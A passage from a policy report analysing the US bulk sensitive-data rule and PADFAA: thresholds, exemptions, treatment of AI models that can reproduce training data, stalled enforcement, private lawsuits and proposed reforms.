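A seller violates the central ban only if it acts "knowingly," meaning it knew or reasonably should have known the relevant facts. Sanctions under the same emergency law usually punish violations regardless of what the seller knew. Under the bulk data rule, a broker that took reasonable precautions and was still deceived is generally not liable, but one that ignored warning signs can be. Broker 4 in the Duke study admitted that it could not vet a buyer that appeared to be in Singapore, then sold it military records. If the buyer had been a front for Beijing and the rule had been in force, the broker would have struggled to show that it could not have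 known.

### Six kinds of data and their thresholds

The rule covers six categories of sensitive personal data, and most of its provisions apply only to bulk amounts. The table lists the thresholds from section 202.205. Human 'omic data is one category but has two thresholds.

| Category | Examples | Bulk if the data covers more than |
|---|---|---|
| Human 'omic data: genomic | DNA sequences, genetic test results | 100 people |
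| Human 'omic data: other | Large-scale measurements of proteins, RNA or gene regulation | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | Face scans, voiceprints, fingerprints, a person's gait | 1,000 people |
| Precise geolocation | A position accurate to within 1,000 meters | 1,000 devices |
| Personal health data | Diagnoses, prescriptions, exercise logs | 10,000 people |
| Personal financial data | Card purchases, debts, credit reports | 10,000 people |
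| Covered personal identifiers | A name with a Social Security number, or an advertising identifier with an email address | 100,000 people |

Only Americans and their devices count toward these numbers, so the German phone data that journalists received from an American broker would fall outside the rule, except for phones linked to Americans.

A seller has to add up all the data it has provided to the same buyer over the previous 12 months. If a file mixes categories, the lowest threshold among them applies. Adding names to health records, for example, does not raise the limit from 10,000 people to 100,000.

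The department chose the thresholds by order of magnitude, based on how much harm each kind of data could do. It twice asked for evidence to support other numbers but received none it could use. The thresholds are therefore judgments about risk, not measurements of how much data a spy or an AI developer needs.

The department also argued that small samples can reveal a lot about a large population. It cited Meta, which needs a list of only 1,000 customers, with at least 100 from one country, to find a million similar people for an advertiser. But Meta can do this because it already has data on the wider population. A foreign company without such data would learn much less from the same list.

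The rule's definition of covered personal identifiers excludes contact details linked only to other contact details, such as a name with a home address, phone number and email address. The Department of Justice confirmed that American companies may sell such lists to buyers in countries of concern. At the bulk price one broker listed for the Duke team, a Chinese company could buy contact details for 1.5 million Americans for about $15,000 without breaking the rule, as long as nothing in the sale linked those people to sensitive facts such as military service.

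Two identifiers count as linked only if the buyer can connect them using data from its dealings with the same seller or related sellers. If a Chinese company buys device identifiers from one American company and names from an unrelated one, neither sale involves linked identifiers, even if the buyer can match the lists using other data it holds. Biden's order warned about this kind of matching across datasets, but the definition doesn't cover it.

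The rule also does not cover inferences on their own. In the department's example, a hotel payment is financial data, but a label saying that the guest is interested in business travel is not. Gravy Analytics' "Early Risers" label would probably fall outside the rule for the same reason. A label that revealed an illness might still count as health data.

### Records about the government, in any amount

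The rule covers government-related data in any amount. This data comes in two kinds. One is precise geolocation data from places on an official list of sensitive sites, so even one phone's record from such a place counts. The other is sensitive personal data that a seller markets as being about current or recent government employees or contractors, including members of the military, or about former senior officials.

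Whether data about people counts as government-related depends on how the seller describes it. A general file that includes thousands of soldiers does not count, but the same records do if a company advertises them as "military personnel who like to read," one of the rule's examples. The description can also turn contact details into sensitive data. Home addresses alone are not sensitive under the rule, but a list sold as the home addresses of active-duty officers in a Maryland county is.

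All eight of the Duke team's purchases would probably meet this test, since the brokers marketed the data as covering service members, veterans, or their relatives and friends. If so, a broker could not lawfully sell those files to a Chinese company today, no matter how few people they covered.

The list of places offers less protection abroad. The military sites the department added in the final rule are in the United States and its territories, though it said it might add embassies and consulates later. The journalists' sample showed up to 189 phones at Büchel Air Base in Germany. Even if all of them had belonged to Americans, the extract would have been below the 1,000-device threshold, so an American broker could probably have sold it to a Chinese buyer as long as it did not market the phones as belonging to US personnel.

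### Why removing names does not help

The bulk data rule covers sensitive data even if it is anonymized, encrypted or stored with codes in place of names. One reason is that people could be re-identified. The department also pointed to harms that do not require identifying anyone. For example, anonymous location data can show when a military base changes shifts, and genomic data could help a country develop biological weapons.

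Under the US rule, a broker cannot defend a sale of coded records to China by arguing that the buyer could not identify the people in them. European courts and lawmakers, by contrast, have been moving toward a test of whether the particular recipient can identify them.

Encrypting the data does not make a prohibited sale legal either. In one of the rule's examples, a cloud company that stores genomic data breaks the law by hiring IT staff in a country of concern, even though they can access the data only in encrypted form. Good encryption and anonymization do help with some less sensitive arrangements, which the rule allows on certain conditions.

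The rule lists internet addresses as identifiers, but a single identifier linked to nothing else is not sensitive personal data. A company may therefore sell a Chinese buyer a list of millions of internet addresses and nothing else. The department recognized that an internet address can hint at a device's location, but decided not to treat it as precise geolocation because it may not reveal enough about a specific device.

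Adding advertising identifiers changes the result because each record then has two linked identifiers, which are enough to recognize the same phone in other datasets. Together they count as covered personal identifiers, which have a threshold of 100,000 people. If the file also contains coordinates, the threshold falls to 1,000 devices.

This matters for advertising auctions, where bid requests often include all three items. In the rule's examples, an American app developer breaks the rule if it passes the internet addresses and advertising identifiers of more than 100,000 American devices to a Chinese exchange in a year. If the developer instead uses an American exchange that forwards this data to advertisers in China, the exchange breaks the rule. The rule therefore covers data sent to bidders who lose the auction as well as to the one who wins.

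### Prohibited, restricted and exempt

American companies may not sell bulk or government-related data to a covered person on any terms, unless an exemption or license applies. The same ban applies to every kind of deal involving bulk 'omic data or the blood and tissue samples it could come from, except samples meant for medical care.

For other data, companies may still hire workers or vendors who are covered persons, or accept investments from them. These "restricted transactions" are legal only if the company meets security requirements written by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The company must use measures such as masking, encryption or blocking access to keep the covered person from seeing usable data. It must also check its partners, commission a yearly audit and keep records for ten years.

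In one of the rule's examples, an American financial company hires a data scientist who lives in China to develop an AI assistant, and the job gives him access to bulk customer records. The company may employ him only if it meets the rule's requirements. In another example, a company has made face scans from public photographs to train face recognition software and wants to hire a project manager who lives in a country of concern. The scans count as biometric identifiers even though the photographs were public. The company could not sell the scans to a Chinese developer, but the developer could make its own from the same photographs.

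The main exemptions protect ordinary business and activities that the emergency law or other US policy already shields:

- **Financial services.** A company can send card details to a Chinese bank to settle a purchase. A payment company that sells its customers' records to a Chinese buyer gets no protection, because the sale is not a normal part of processing payments.
- **Corporate groups.** A company can share data with its Chinese subsidiary for payroll or customer support, but not to develop a financial software tool.
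- **Telecommunications.** Phone companies can exchange data needed for roaming, but this exemption never covers data brokerage.
- **US government business.** Federal agencies, their contractors and projects under federal grants are exempt.
- **Medicine.** Companies can submit coded trial data to foreign drug regulators, and some clinical research is exempt.
- **Expressive material.** Publications, films, photographs and similar works can cross borders freely.

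People's consent to the sale of their data does not exempt the sale from the rule. The exemption for expressive material may matter most for general language models, because the text that some brokers sell, such as forum posts, probably qualifies. Much of that text is also public, and the rule's definition of sensitive data excludes information lawfully available in widely distributed media. So the rule probably allows an American company to sell forum posts to a Chinese chatbot developer. The expressive material exemption does not cover a dataset of sensitive records that a seller builds to a buyer's specifications.

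The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $368,136, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal. A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The Duke team's eight purchases cost about $10,000 in total, so a single fine could be more than 30 times what the brokers earned, though whether that deters them depends on enforcement.

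### One sale, just under and just over the line

Suppose an American broker wants to sell the locations of 950 American phones, and later a similar file on 1,050 phones. None of the locations is at a listed government site, and the broker does not market the data as covering government staff.

| Buyer | 950 phones | 1,050 phones |
|---|---|---|
| A company in Shanghai | Legal | Illegal |
| A Singapore reseller half owned by that company | Legal | Illegal |
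| An independent Singapore reseller | Legal, with no conditions | Legal if the contract bars resale to covered persons |
| The Shanghai company's US subsidiary | Legal | Legal, but the subsidiary may not sell the file to its parent |

The broker cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the larger file. If it sells the Shanghai company 950 phones in March and 950 different ones in June, the total is 1,900 and the June sale is illegal. But the count starts again with each seller. Twenty unrelated brokers could each sell the same company 950 different phones, giving it 19,000 without any of them passing the threshold. The department knew about this problem. In defending its low thresholds, it described 50 companies each giving the same covered person the genomes of 99 Americans, nearly 5,000 in total.

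Small files are more useful for targeting people than for training models. AI agents in the Swiss experiment cost $2.24 per attempt, so a buyer could try to identify the owners of all 950 phones for about $2,100. In the Alipay study, a model of users' behavior kept improving until it had data on about 30 million people. A Chinese buyer that stayed under the threshold with every seller would need about 30,000 sellers to collect data on that many phones in a year. The thresholds therefore effectively prevent direct purchases large enough for training, but they still allow a buyer to purchase a few hundred people's movements.

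The reseller route is different because the rule doesn't limit how much data an independent foreign company can buy. A Singapore company could lawfully buy the locations of 30 million American phones if it agreed to the required contract term. *Other prohibited data-brokerage transactions involving potential onward transfer to countries of concern*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the American seller to make the buyer promise not to sell or license the same data to a country of concern or covered person. The seller must also report any known or suspected breach of that promise within 14 days. Duke's three purchases through the Singapore identity would still be legal if the contracts contained this term.

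The promise binds only the first foreign buyer. If the Singapore company sold the file to a dealer in Malaysia, which sold it to a buyer in Shanghai, neither foreign seller would necessarily have broken a promise that the rule requires. The American broker would be liable if it had arranged the resales to evade the rule or had sold the file without requiring the promise. Foreign companies can also violate the ban on evasion, though the US government would find it harder to punish them.

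The Department of Justice declined to prescribe how brokers should check on their foreign customers, but it expects them to do enough to be able to report violations, which could include periodic reviews. In its paperwork estimates, the department predicted that 300 to 450 companies a year would report suspected violations of the resale ban, while 15 to 25 would report rejecting an illegal offer. These rough planning figures suggest that it expected foreign buyers to break the ban fairly often.

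### A chatbot that can repeat medical records

The rule treats an AI model as a possible way to get at the data behind it. The main example is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025), and if the parent company is Chinese, it works like this:

1. A Chinese company has an American subsidiary, which trains a chatbot in the United States on the health data of more than 10,000 Americans. The subsidiary is a US person and the parent is a covered person.
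2. The chatbot's main purpose is something else, but it can reproduce the health data in answer to questions.
3. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent.
4. A subscription to a chatbot does not necessarily give the customer access to the training data. Here it does, because the parent can get the records by asking for them.
5. The parent did not collect the data from the patients, so the subscription counts as data brokerage.
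6. The subsidiary knew, or should have known, that the chatbot could reveal the data. It has therefore broken the rule, even though the contract promised only a chatbot.

By the same logic, a foreign customer who is not a covered person would have to agree to the resale ban before subscribing, because the chatbot would give that customer access too. An American company that sells such a chatbot abroad therefore has good reason to find out what the chatbot can reveal.

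The example leaves open how much training data a model must reveal for the rule to apply. Suppose a chatbot was trained on a million people's health records and a test extracts 500 of them. On one reading, the customer has access to data on only 500 people, well below the threshold of 10,000. On another, the whole training set should count, because the customer might extract many more records with better questions than the test used.

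### A model that has learned only patterns

Another of the rule's examples originally posed a broader threat to AI companies. In the final version, an American gambling website trains an algorithm on customers' personal identifiers to find impulsive people and show them advertisements. A Chinese company's American subsidiary then licenses the algorithm so that its parent can extract the customers' data, which the rule treats as illegal evasion.

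The draft example did not make clear whether the algorithm could reveal the data. A commenter worried that licensing any advertising model trained on personal data might be illegal. The Department of Justice agreed that the core question was whether the model could reveal the data, and rewrote the example. It added that licensing a classifier, a model that sorts people or things into groups, does not violate the rule if the classifier cannot reveal its training data. Access to an algorithm trained on bulk personal data does not by itself count as access to the data.

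A model that has learned patterns but cannot reproduce records therefore seems to fall outside the rule. In another example, an American company with a self-driving car platform sells its cars' locations to its parent in a country of concern to help develop AI. That sale is illegal, but the rule would apparently allow the company to train the model itself in the United States and license it to the parent, if the model could not reveal where particular cars had been.

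A Chinese company's American subsidiary could buy the movements of 30 million phones from American brokers, train a model to predict how Americans move, and license the model to Beijing. The brokers' sales would be between US persons, and the model would contain no recoverable records. The department could stop this by naming the subsidiary as a covered person, or it might argue that the arrangement was meant to evade the rule. For the second, it would have to explain how licensing a model that gives no access to data could evade a ban on such access.

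There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. A model that can't return anyone's records wouldn't help a spy find where a particular officer lives, and blackmail requires facts about a real person. A broader rule might also cover fraud detectors, medical software and many other commercial products trained on Americans' data. The department wrote the rule to match the emergency order, which was mainly about access to records.

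But Biden's order also warned that hostile countries would use the data to build and refine AI, and a finished model gives them the result of that work. A foreign buyer with a good predictive model may not need the records.

Some products fall between data and models, such as the numerical summaries of cardholders that Visa's model produces. A table of these summaries for 20,000 Americans would probably count as bulk financial data in coded form, because each row describes one person's purchases. The model itself would probably not count. A company that licensed the model with the stored summaries would be selling both the data and the model.

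A company may also honestly believe that its model can't reveal its training data, then learn otherwise as researchers find better ways to extract it. One commenter asked the department to require actual knowledge for any violation involving AI, and another warned that, under the chatbot example, any technology vulnerable to attack could be a potential violation. The department refused to change the standard, so a company may be liable if it ignores published extraction methods that would work on its model. The rule does not specify a test that would show a model is safe.

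Data brokerage requires payment or another valuable benefit, so an American developer that lets anyone download a model for free might not be engaged in it, even if the model can repeat Americans' medical records. None of the rule's examples covers a free release.

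## Is the US rule enforced, and what falls outside it?

By early December 2026, 20 months after the bulk data rule took effect, the Justice Department had not announced a case, a license or an advisory opinion under it. The FTC had also not announced a case under the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (PADFAA), which targets the same trade and forbids some sales that the bulk data rule allows. Even if both agencies fully enforced these laws, a foreign company could still lawfully buy enough of Americans' records to train a model on them.

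### What PADFAA adds

Congress passed PADFAA in April 2024, and it took effect that June. It bars data brokers from selling or otherwise making available sensitive data about people living in the United States to four hostile countries or to companies tied to them. The table compares it with the bulk data rule, using PADFAA's definitions in the U.S. Code.

| | PADFAA | Bulk data rule |
|---|---|---|
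| Sellers covered | Companies paid to pass on data they did not collect directly from the people it describes | Any US person, including a company selling its own customers' data |
| Data covered | 17 types, including health, income, religion, precise geolocation, private messages, browsing across websites and military status | Six categories, plus data about government sites and staff |
| Smallest sale covered | One person's record | From just over 100 to just over 100,000 people, depending on the category; any amount of government-related data |
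| Countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | The same four, plus Cuba and Venezuela |
| Ownership stake that bars a buyer | 20% | 50% |
| Sales to other countries | No restriction | Buyer must promise not to resell to the listed countries |
| Enforcer | FTC | Justice Department |
| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation | Civil: $368,136 or twice the deal's value, whichever is greater. Criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison |

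PADFAA has no threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *FTC Looks to Leverage PADFAA Enforcement* stresses. An American broker that bought the locations of 950 phones from an app company and resold them to a company in Shanghai would comply with the bulk data rule but violate PADFAA.

PADFAA also covers the Shanghai company's American subsidiary, because a Chinese company owns more than 20% of it. Brokers therefore could not lawfully sell the subsidiary data on the movements of 30 million phones for training a model, although the bulk data rule alone would seem to permit the sales.

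PADFAA also covers inferred traits more broadly than the bulk data rule, which does not cover most inferences sold on their own. PADFAA applies to information that "describes or reveals" someone's health or income, so a broker's guess that a person is ill or poor might count.

In other ways PADFAA is narrower than the bulk data rule. A carmaker that sells its own drivers' locations is not a data broker under PADFAA, because it collected them from the drivers itself. PADFAA lets a Chinese contractor process an American company's data on that company's instructions, whereas the bulk data rule would impose security requirements. PADFAA also exempts a company to the extent that sensitive data is not the product it offers. A chatbot that can repeat patients' records might therefore fall outside PADFAA, although the bulk data rule treats it as a way to sell those records.

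Swire (2024), a white paper on PADFAA's definitions, found some of them ambiguous. For example, X-Mode, which put its own SDK into other companies' apps, could argue that it was not a broker because it collected locations directly from phone owners, even though most of those owners had never heard of it.

### The FTC's warning letters

On February 9, 2026, the FTC sent warning letters to 13 data brokers. The template published by the FTC (2026) told each company that it had offered products involving people's military status and urged it to review its practices, but said that receiving the letter did not mean a company had broken the law. Wiley Rein's *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Data Brokers on PADFA Compliance* notes that the agency did not name the recipients or allege specific violations.

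Under PADFAA, a broker may offer a list of soldiers for sale and breaks the law only by selling it to a forbidden buyer, so the letters are not evidence that any broker sold military data to a hostile country. The agency sent the letters more than two years after the Duke study showed that brokers were selling such lists.

The letters may still help the FTC in court. It can seek the $53,088 penalty only from a company that knew, or should have known, that the law prohibited its conduct, and the 13 recipients would now struggle to claim ignorance. PADFAA does not specify whether a file of 5,000 people is one violation or 5,000. The maximum penalty would be about $53,000 if it is one and $265 million if it is 5,000, so the threat to brokers would depend largely on how a court counts violations.

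The FTC could start with the brokers that told California they had foreign customers. If one of them sold a Chinese company only work email addresses, it probably did not break PADFAA, but including incomes or locations would have made the sale illegal. The FTC can demand the contracts, which the public can't see.

States can also act. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general has set up a unit to pursue companies that mishandle Floridians' data or transfer it to foreign adversaries, particularly companies with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The law firm calls the unit the first of its kind.

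### A program without a budget

The Justice Department published a compliance guide, answers to more than 100 common questions, and an enforcement policy on April 11, 2025, three days after the bulk data rule took effect. In the press release, *Justice Department Implements Critical National Security Program* (2025), Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche asked why an adversary would bother with hacking to get data "when you can just buy it on the open market."

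The enforcement policy gave companies 90 days, until July 8, 2025, to adapt. During that time, the department would hold off on civil action against companies making a good faith effort to comply.

The department also supplied model wording for contracts with foreign buyers, which Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) reproduces. The buyer agrees not to sell the data to a country of concern or covered person, and not to let others do so. The second promise partly addresses chains of resales, since a Singapore buyer that resold the data without restrictions might be breaking its contract. However, the American broker would have to discover the breach and sue abroad, and it has little reason to look for breaches once it has been paid.

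Lawyers expected the Justice Department to enforce the rule. In mid-2025, Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Poised to Pounce on Data Security Violators* reported that the department was already looking for potential violations. In an October white paper, Steptoe (2025) expected the Trump administration to emphasize enforcement, but noted that the department's National Security Division had historically prosecuted crimes rather than regulated data transfers.

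In May 2026, the Department of Justice's web page on the program listed its guidance, last updated in September 2025, but no licenses, advisory opinions or cases. The department has not announced any since. It could be privately investigating companies or answering some of them, but other brokers would not learn from that what the department will tolerate.

Lee Licata helped build the program and was the first deputy chief for data security in the section that runs it. In August 2026, he wrote that the program had "largely remained inert" since the guidance came out. He points to heavy staff losses in the National Security Division, the complexity of the rule, and a wider US reluctance to name China when addressing technology risks. He also reports speculation that the department wants to hand licensing, advisory opinions and civil enforcement to another agency and keep only criminal cases.

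Licata's strongest evidence is the budget. He says the administration's request for fiscal year 2027 includes no money for the bulk data program, although the department had told Congress it would need about $15 million a year. By comparison, Congress authorized $150 million a year for the Treasury Department's program restricting American investment in sensitive foreign technology. Licata wants the bulk data program to survive and grow, so he has a reason to stress its neglect, but the department's own web page is consistent with his account.

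Criminal cases alone would probably not be enough to enforce the rule. Prosecutors have to show that a violation was willful, which is hard when the rule is so complicated. Licata argues that most of the deals it covers involve companies that want to comply but do not know how. These companies have paid for audits and data reviews while waiting for the department to answer questions, but brokers willing to take risks have not seen anyone punished.

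It is not unusual for a new program to have no cases after 20 months. According to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty*, the Treasury imposed its first penalty under the investment program, $200,000, in July 2026, about a year and a half after that program's rules took effect. The Treasury did not announce the penalty until October, so the Justice Department could also have acted without announcing it yet. The lack of funding is a better reason to expect little enforcement.

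### Lawsuits by the people in the data

Private citizens can't sue under the bulk data rule, but some have used it to support claims under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, the federal wiretap law, which prohibits intercepting the contents of electronic communications. Companies that track people online usually respond that one party to the communication, such as the website, agreed to the tracking. This defense fails if the purpose of the interception was to commit a crime or a tort, a civil wrong for which a court can award damages. The plaintiffs argue that sending the data to a Chinese company in violation of the bulk data rule was such a purpose.

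Hunton's *Plaintiffs Allege Violation of Bulk Data Transfer Rule in Class Actions* describes what appear to be the first two suits of this kind, filed on September 2, 2025, against the advertising companies Xandr and Index Exchange. The suit against Index Exchange has gone further. The plaintiff, Baker, alleges that Index Exchange, which runs advertising auctions, sent the shopping platform Temu bid requests containing internet addresses, advertising identifiers, and inferences about people's locations and interests.

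On June 16, 2026, Judge Matthew Kennelly in Illinois refused to dismiss the case. According to Ropes & Gray's *Federal District Court Allows Bulk Data Rule-Based Class Claim to Proceed* (2026), it was the first claim based on the rule to survive this stage. The judge did not decide whether the company had broken either law. He left open whether the data exceeded the rule's thresholds, whether Temu was a covered person, and whether the bid requests revealed the "contents" of communications.

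Index Exchange's Canadian parent argued that the rule did not apply to it. According to National Law Review's *Increasing Risks for the Advertising Ecosystem* (2026), the court answered that the rule applied to the company's employees in the United States, who had allegedly made the transfers possible, and that the parent could be liable for what they did. A foreign broker with staff in the United States might face the same argument, but one with no presence there would not.

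Plaintiffs have filed many similar suits. One accuses the computer maker Lenovo of sending data about its website's visitors to China, which Lenovo denies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lenovo denies allegations of transferring data to China*. In April, it was uncertain whether courts would accept the suit's legal theory, according to Orrick's *Lenovo Class Action Tests New ‘Bulk Transfer’ Theory for Web Tracking Data* (2026). Another suit alleges that Google shared data with Temu and with a firm that the Pentagon calls a Chinese military company (Law360's *Google Data Sharing With Temu Violates DOJ Rule, Suit Says*). In late July, two similar cases in California were awaiting rulings on whether to dismiss them.

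If these suits succeed, they could cost companies far more than the government's civil penalties. The wiretap law allows each person damages of $100 a day or $10,000, whichever is greater. A transfer of linked identifiers violates the bulk data rule only if it covers more than 100,000 people, so a class that included all of them could in theory claim more than $1 billion. The department's maximum civil penalty for the same transfer would be $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

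Private suits are much less useful against brokers. A technically skilled user can sometimes see a website send data to another company, but outsiders cannot see a broker deliver a file to a customer. The broker may also not have intercepted anything, because another company collected the data. These suits may discourage advertising exchanges from sending bid requests to Chinese bidders and could turn up evidence for the Justice Department, but they are unlikely to uncover sales like those the Duke team arranged.

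### What stays legal

The table lists seven kinds of transfer that the bulk data rule would not cover even if it were fully enforced. Section numbers refer to the final rule, the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025).

| Outside the bulk data rule | Provision that leaves it out | Does PADFAA cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sales between US persons | § 202.211: US persons are not covered persons unless the attorney general names them | Yes, if a broker sells to a company at least 20% owned from one of the four countries |
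| Sales by foreign brokers | § 202.301: the ban applies to US persons | Perhaps; the text does not limit "data broker" to American companies |
| Data sold before April 8, 2025 | § 202.301: the ban starts on the rule's effective date | Only sales since June 2024 |
| Transfers with no payment or other benefit | § 202.214: data brokerage is a commercial deal | Perhaps, if the giver also sells data |
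| Quantities under the thresholds | § 202.205: definition of "bulk" | Yes, if the seller is a broker |
| Sales to a buyer who deceives a careful seller | § 202.301: the ban covers only "knowing" sales | The sale is illegal, but the seller would probably owe no penalty |
| Sales to buyers in countries not listed | § 202.209: six countries of concern | No |

The entry on unpaid transfers depends on PADFAA's wording. A company is a data broker if it provides data "for valuable consideration," but the ban itself does not mention payment. A broker that gives a Chinese company a free sample, like the one the German journalists received, may therefore break PADFAA. No court is known to have ruled on this.

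The largest gap for AI development is that the list of countries of concern leaves out countries such as Singapore. An independent company there that has bought the locations of 30 million American phones, and promised not to resell them to a country of concern, could train a model on them and license the model to a company in Shanghai. The department's model contract bars resale of the data "or any part thereof," but a model that cannot reproduce anyone's record is probably not part of the data, so the Singapore company would seem to have kept its promise. If the two companies had arranged the purchase in advance, the department could call the arrangement evasion, but it would have to find out about it first.

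The next most serious gap is that companies can sell their own customers' records. This matters because companies such as Visa and Ant trained the best models of behavior on such records. If an American payment company sold its customers' histories to a Chinese company's American subsidiary for training a model, it would not be a broker under PADFAA, and the bulk data rule would not cover the sale. Contracts, state privacy laws and fear of bad publicity might still prevent it.

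Data that brokers sold before the laws took effect is probably more useful for training than for spying. A location file from 2023 is unreliable for finding where a soldier sleeps now, but people's routines change slowly, so a model could still learn from it how Americans commute and shop. Nobody knows how much of this data foreign companies already hold.

Foreign brokers could supply fresh data in similar amounts. A European advertising company with no American staff can receive bid requests about American phones and sell the records to a buyer in Shanghai without violating the bulk data rule. Even if PADFAA applies to the company, the FTC would struggle to collect a penalty if it has no assets in the United States. An American exchange that sold it the bid requests would have to make it promise not to resell them to covered persons, and that promise may be the only legal obstacle to the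 resale.

Buyers can also use deception to get files of any size, because a front company with convincing documents can order as much as a genuine customer. Small quantities matter less for training, and PADFAA now forbids brokers to sell even small files to the four countries. Free transfers matter mainly for face recognition, where developers have used public releases such as Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M.

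Neither the bulk data rule nor PADFAA does much to limit general language models. Like the bulk data rule, PADFAA would usually allow the sale of forum posts to a Chinese developer, because it excludes information from websites open to everyone. Both laws also barely restrict American data vendors from selling problems and worked answers to Chinese labs, because these contain little personal data.

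## What would narrow the gap, and at what cost?

Former officials, privacy groups and researchers have proposed several ways to make these purchases harder. Each would address a different part of the problem: whether the data is for sale, whether the law stops the sale, whether an excluded buyer can get the data anyway, or whether the data ends up improving an AI model.

### Fund the bulk data rule and put it in a statute

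Licata wants Congress to write the bulk data rule into law and fund the Justice Department to administer it. The ban on selling to hostile countries already exists, so his plan would work by making brokers expect enforcement.

The rule rests on an executive order, which any president can rescind. Licata cites two programs that began with executive orders and later gained a basis in statute. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States dates from 1975, and Congress gave it a statutory basis in 1988 and overhauled it in 2018. The Treasury's limits on investment in foreign technology date from August 2023 and became statute in December 2025.

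He would phase the program in, starting with genomic data. Few companies handle it, their compliance staff are experienced, and the security case is clearest because the data could help a country develop biological weapons. Data brokers would come next, once the department had hired more people. He would have the department answer companies' questions and issue licenses before it expanded enforcement. The department would then pursue willful violators, using tips from paid whistleblowers, private lawsuits and the intelligence agencies.

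This order suits a small staff, but it delays action on the trade with the most evidence. If funding for more staff never came, the program could stop at genomics and never reach the location brokers.

The rule would cost the government about $15 million a year and companies far more. The Department of Justice put the total at about $459 million a year, spread over some 3,000 companies that sell data and 1,500 that hire, buy services from or take investment from covered persons. It assumed compliance would cost a small company about $32,380 a year and the largest $400,460. A small broker charging 20 cents a record would have to sell about 162,000 records to cover its compliance costs, and the department expected that companies whose data sales could not pay for compliance would have a reason to leave the market.

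The department had little data on these markets and called its estimate a best guess built on assumptions. It left out indirect costs as too speculative to quantify and did not put a dollar value on the benefits. It noted that the rule would protect well over 100 million Americans, so the estimated cost is less than $5 a year per person protected. Companies that take the rule seriously are already paying to comply, and funding enforcement would increase the benefit of that spending.

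The technology industry had wanted a narrower rule. CCIA (2024), a trade association of communications and technology companies, asked the department to exempt data that meets an accepted legal standard for anonymity, such as the one in US health privacy law. The request is reasonable for some medical statistics but much weaker for phone locations, from which AI agents in the Swiss experiment correctly named 18 of 43 people. CCIA also wanted to exempt data protected by standard encryption, but a buyer can store an encrypted file for years, hoping to get the key or find a flaw in the encryption.

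CCIA's other main request was to punish only sellers that actually knew they were breaking the rule. It argued that the "should have known" standard is too vague, could push cloud companies to pry into their customers' data, and could drive business to foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones. The department kept the standard. Under CCIA's version, a broker would be safest if it asked its customers no questions. Broker 6 asked none when the Duke team approached it from Singapore.

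Medical researchers have more to fear from a program that begins with genomics. Suppose an American hospital, paid by a charity, hires a Chinese laboratory to analyze the genomes of 150 Americans with a rare disease. The rule bans the contract because the threshold is 100 people, and no security measures can make it legal. The same work would be exempt if a federal grant paid for it. The hospital could apply for a license, but the department has not announced any, so the lack of staff hurts legitimate research as well as enforcement. One commenter in pharmaceutical research also objected to repeating audits and record-keeping it already did. The department replied that companies may use their existing records if those fully meet the rule's requirements.

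Codifying the rule as it stands would also make its gaps permanent. Licata's outline keeps the present thresholds and kinds of deal, so the route through a company in Singapore would stay open. A supporter could reply that Congress has more freedom than the department had under its emergency powers. A statute could extend to sales to a Chinese company's American subsidiary or the licensing of certain trained models, though Licata has proposed neither.

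### Collect and sell less at home

EPIC argues that hostile governments would have nothing to buy if brokers could not collect and sell people's information. Front companies and resellers could not buy the data either.

EPIC's deputy director asked a House subcommittee in June for national rules like Maryland's, with a strict limit on collecting sensitive data and a ban on selling it (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*). Oregon, Virginia and Connecticut have banned the sale of some kinds of sensitive data. Maryland took its limit on collection from the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a federal bill that passed a House committee 53 to 2 but never became law. According to Lawfare, even that bill would not have completely banned brokers from selling location or health data.

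A national rule of this kind would cost more than the bulk data rule because it would apply to every company that holds sensitive data, not just the few thousand that deal with six countries. Free apps would earn less from advertising if they could not share users' locations. Brokers might have to stop supplying some data that banks use to catch fraud and researchers use to study public health, unless Congress wrote exceptions. AI developers would also lose some uses of the data. A strict limit on reuse might allow a payment model like Visa's to detect fraud but not to recommend shops, and this American limit would not apply to Chinese companies such as Ant.

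Republican supporters of a lighter law make a version of this argument. "We're competing with China to regulate," the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, said at the June hearing, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). The reply is that a limit on sensitive data would barely affect the most prominent part of that competition, general language models, which gain little from profiles and locations. The limit would also have benefits unrelated to foreign buyers. A congressional investigation estimated that identity theft resulting from breaches at brokers has cost consumers $20 billion, according to The Markup's *Following Markup investigation, Congress finds data brokers cost consumers tens of billions* (2026).

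The bill the subcommittee was considering, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SECURE Data Act* (2026), would do much less. In the Office of Rep. Fedorchak's *Fedorchak, Colleagues Unveil National Data Privacy Legislative Framework*, one supporter described it as limiting collection to what is necessary, but the text allows whatever is "reasonably necessary" for the purposes a company itself discloses. A speedometer app that listed advertising among its purposes could therefore keep sending locations to an advertising company if the user consented, as the bill requires for sensitive data. Fitzgerald objects that a company could bundle that consent into its terms of service. Connecticut has a similar limit on collection, which its attorney general has called an "exploitable standard."

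The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects. Its supporters, who include the US Chamber of Commerce and the technology group NetChoice, say that 22 different state privacy laws confuse businesses and leave people in other states unprotected. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said the bill would end Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data and Californians' ability to have every broker delete their records with one request. If he is right, the bill would let brokers resume selling some Americans' data.

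The committee had announced no plans to amend the bill and vote on it when the Miami Herald reported on the hearing. By September, members of this Congress had introduced 49 privacy proposals, three of them rival versions of a comprehensive law, according to Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026). Two narrow proposals had become law, one on intimate images posted without consent and the other restricting credit bureaus' sale of information about mortgage applicants. The mortgage law suggests that Congress can agree to restrict a particular kind of sale even while it is deadlocked over state laws and private lawsuits.

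### Check the buyer and mark the data

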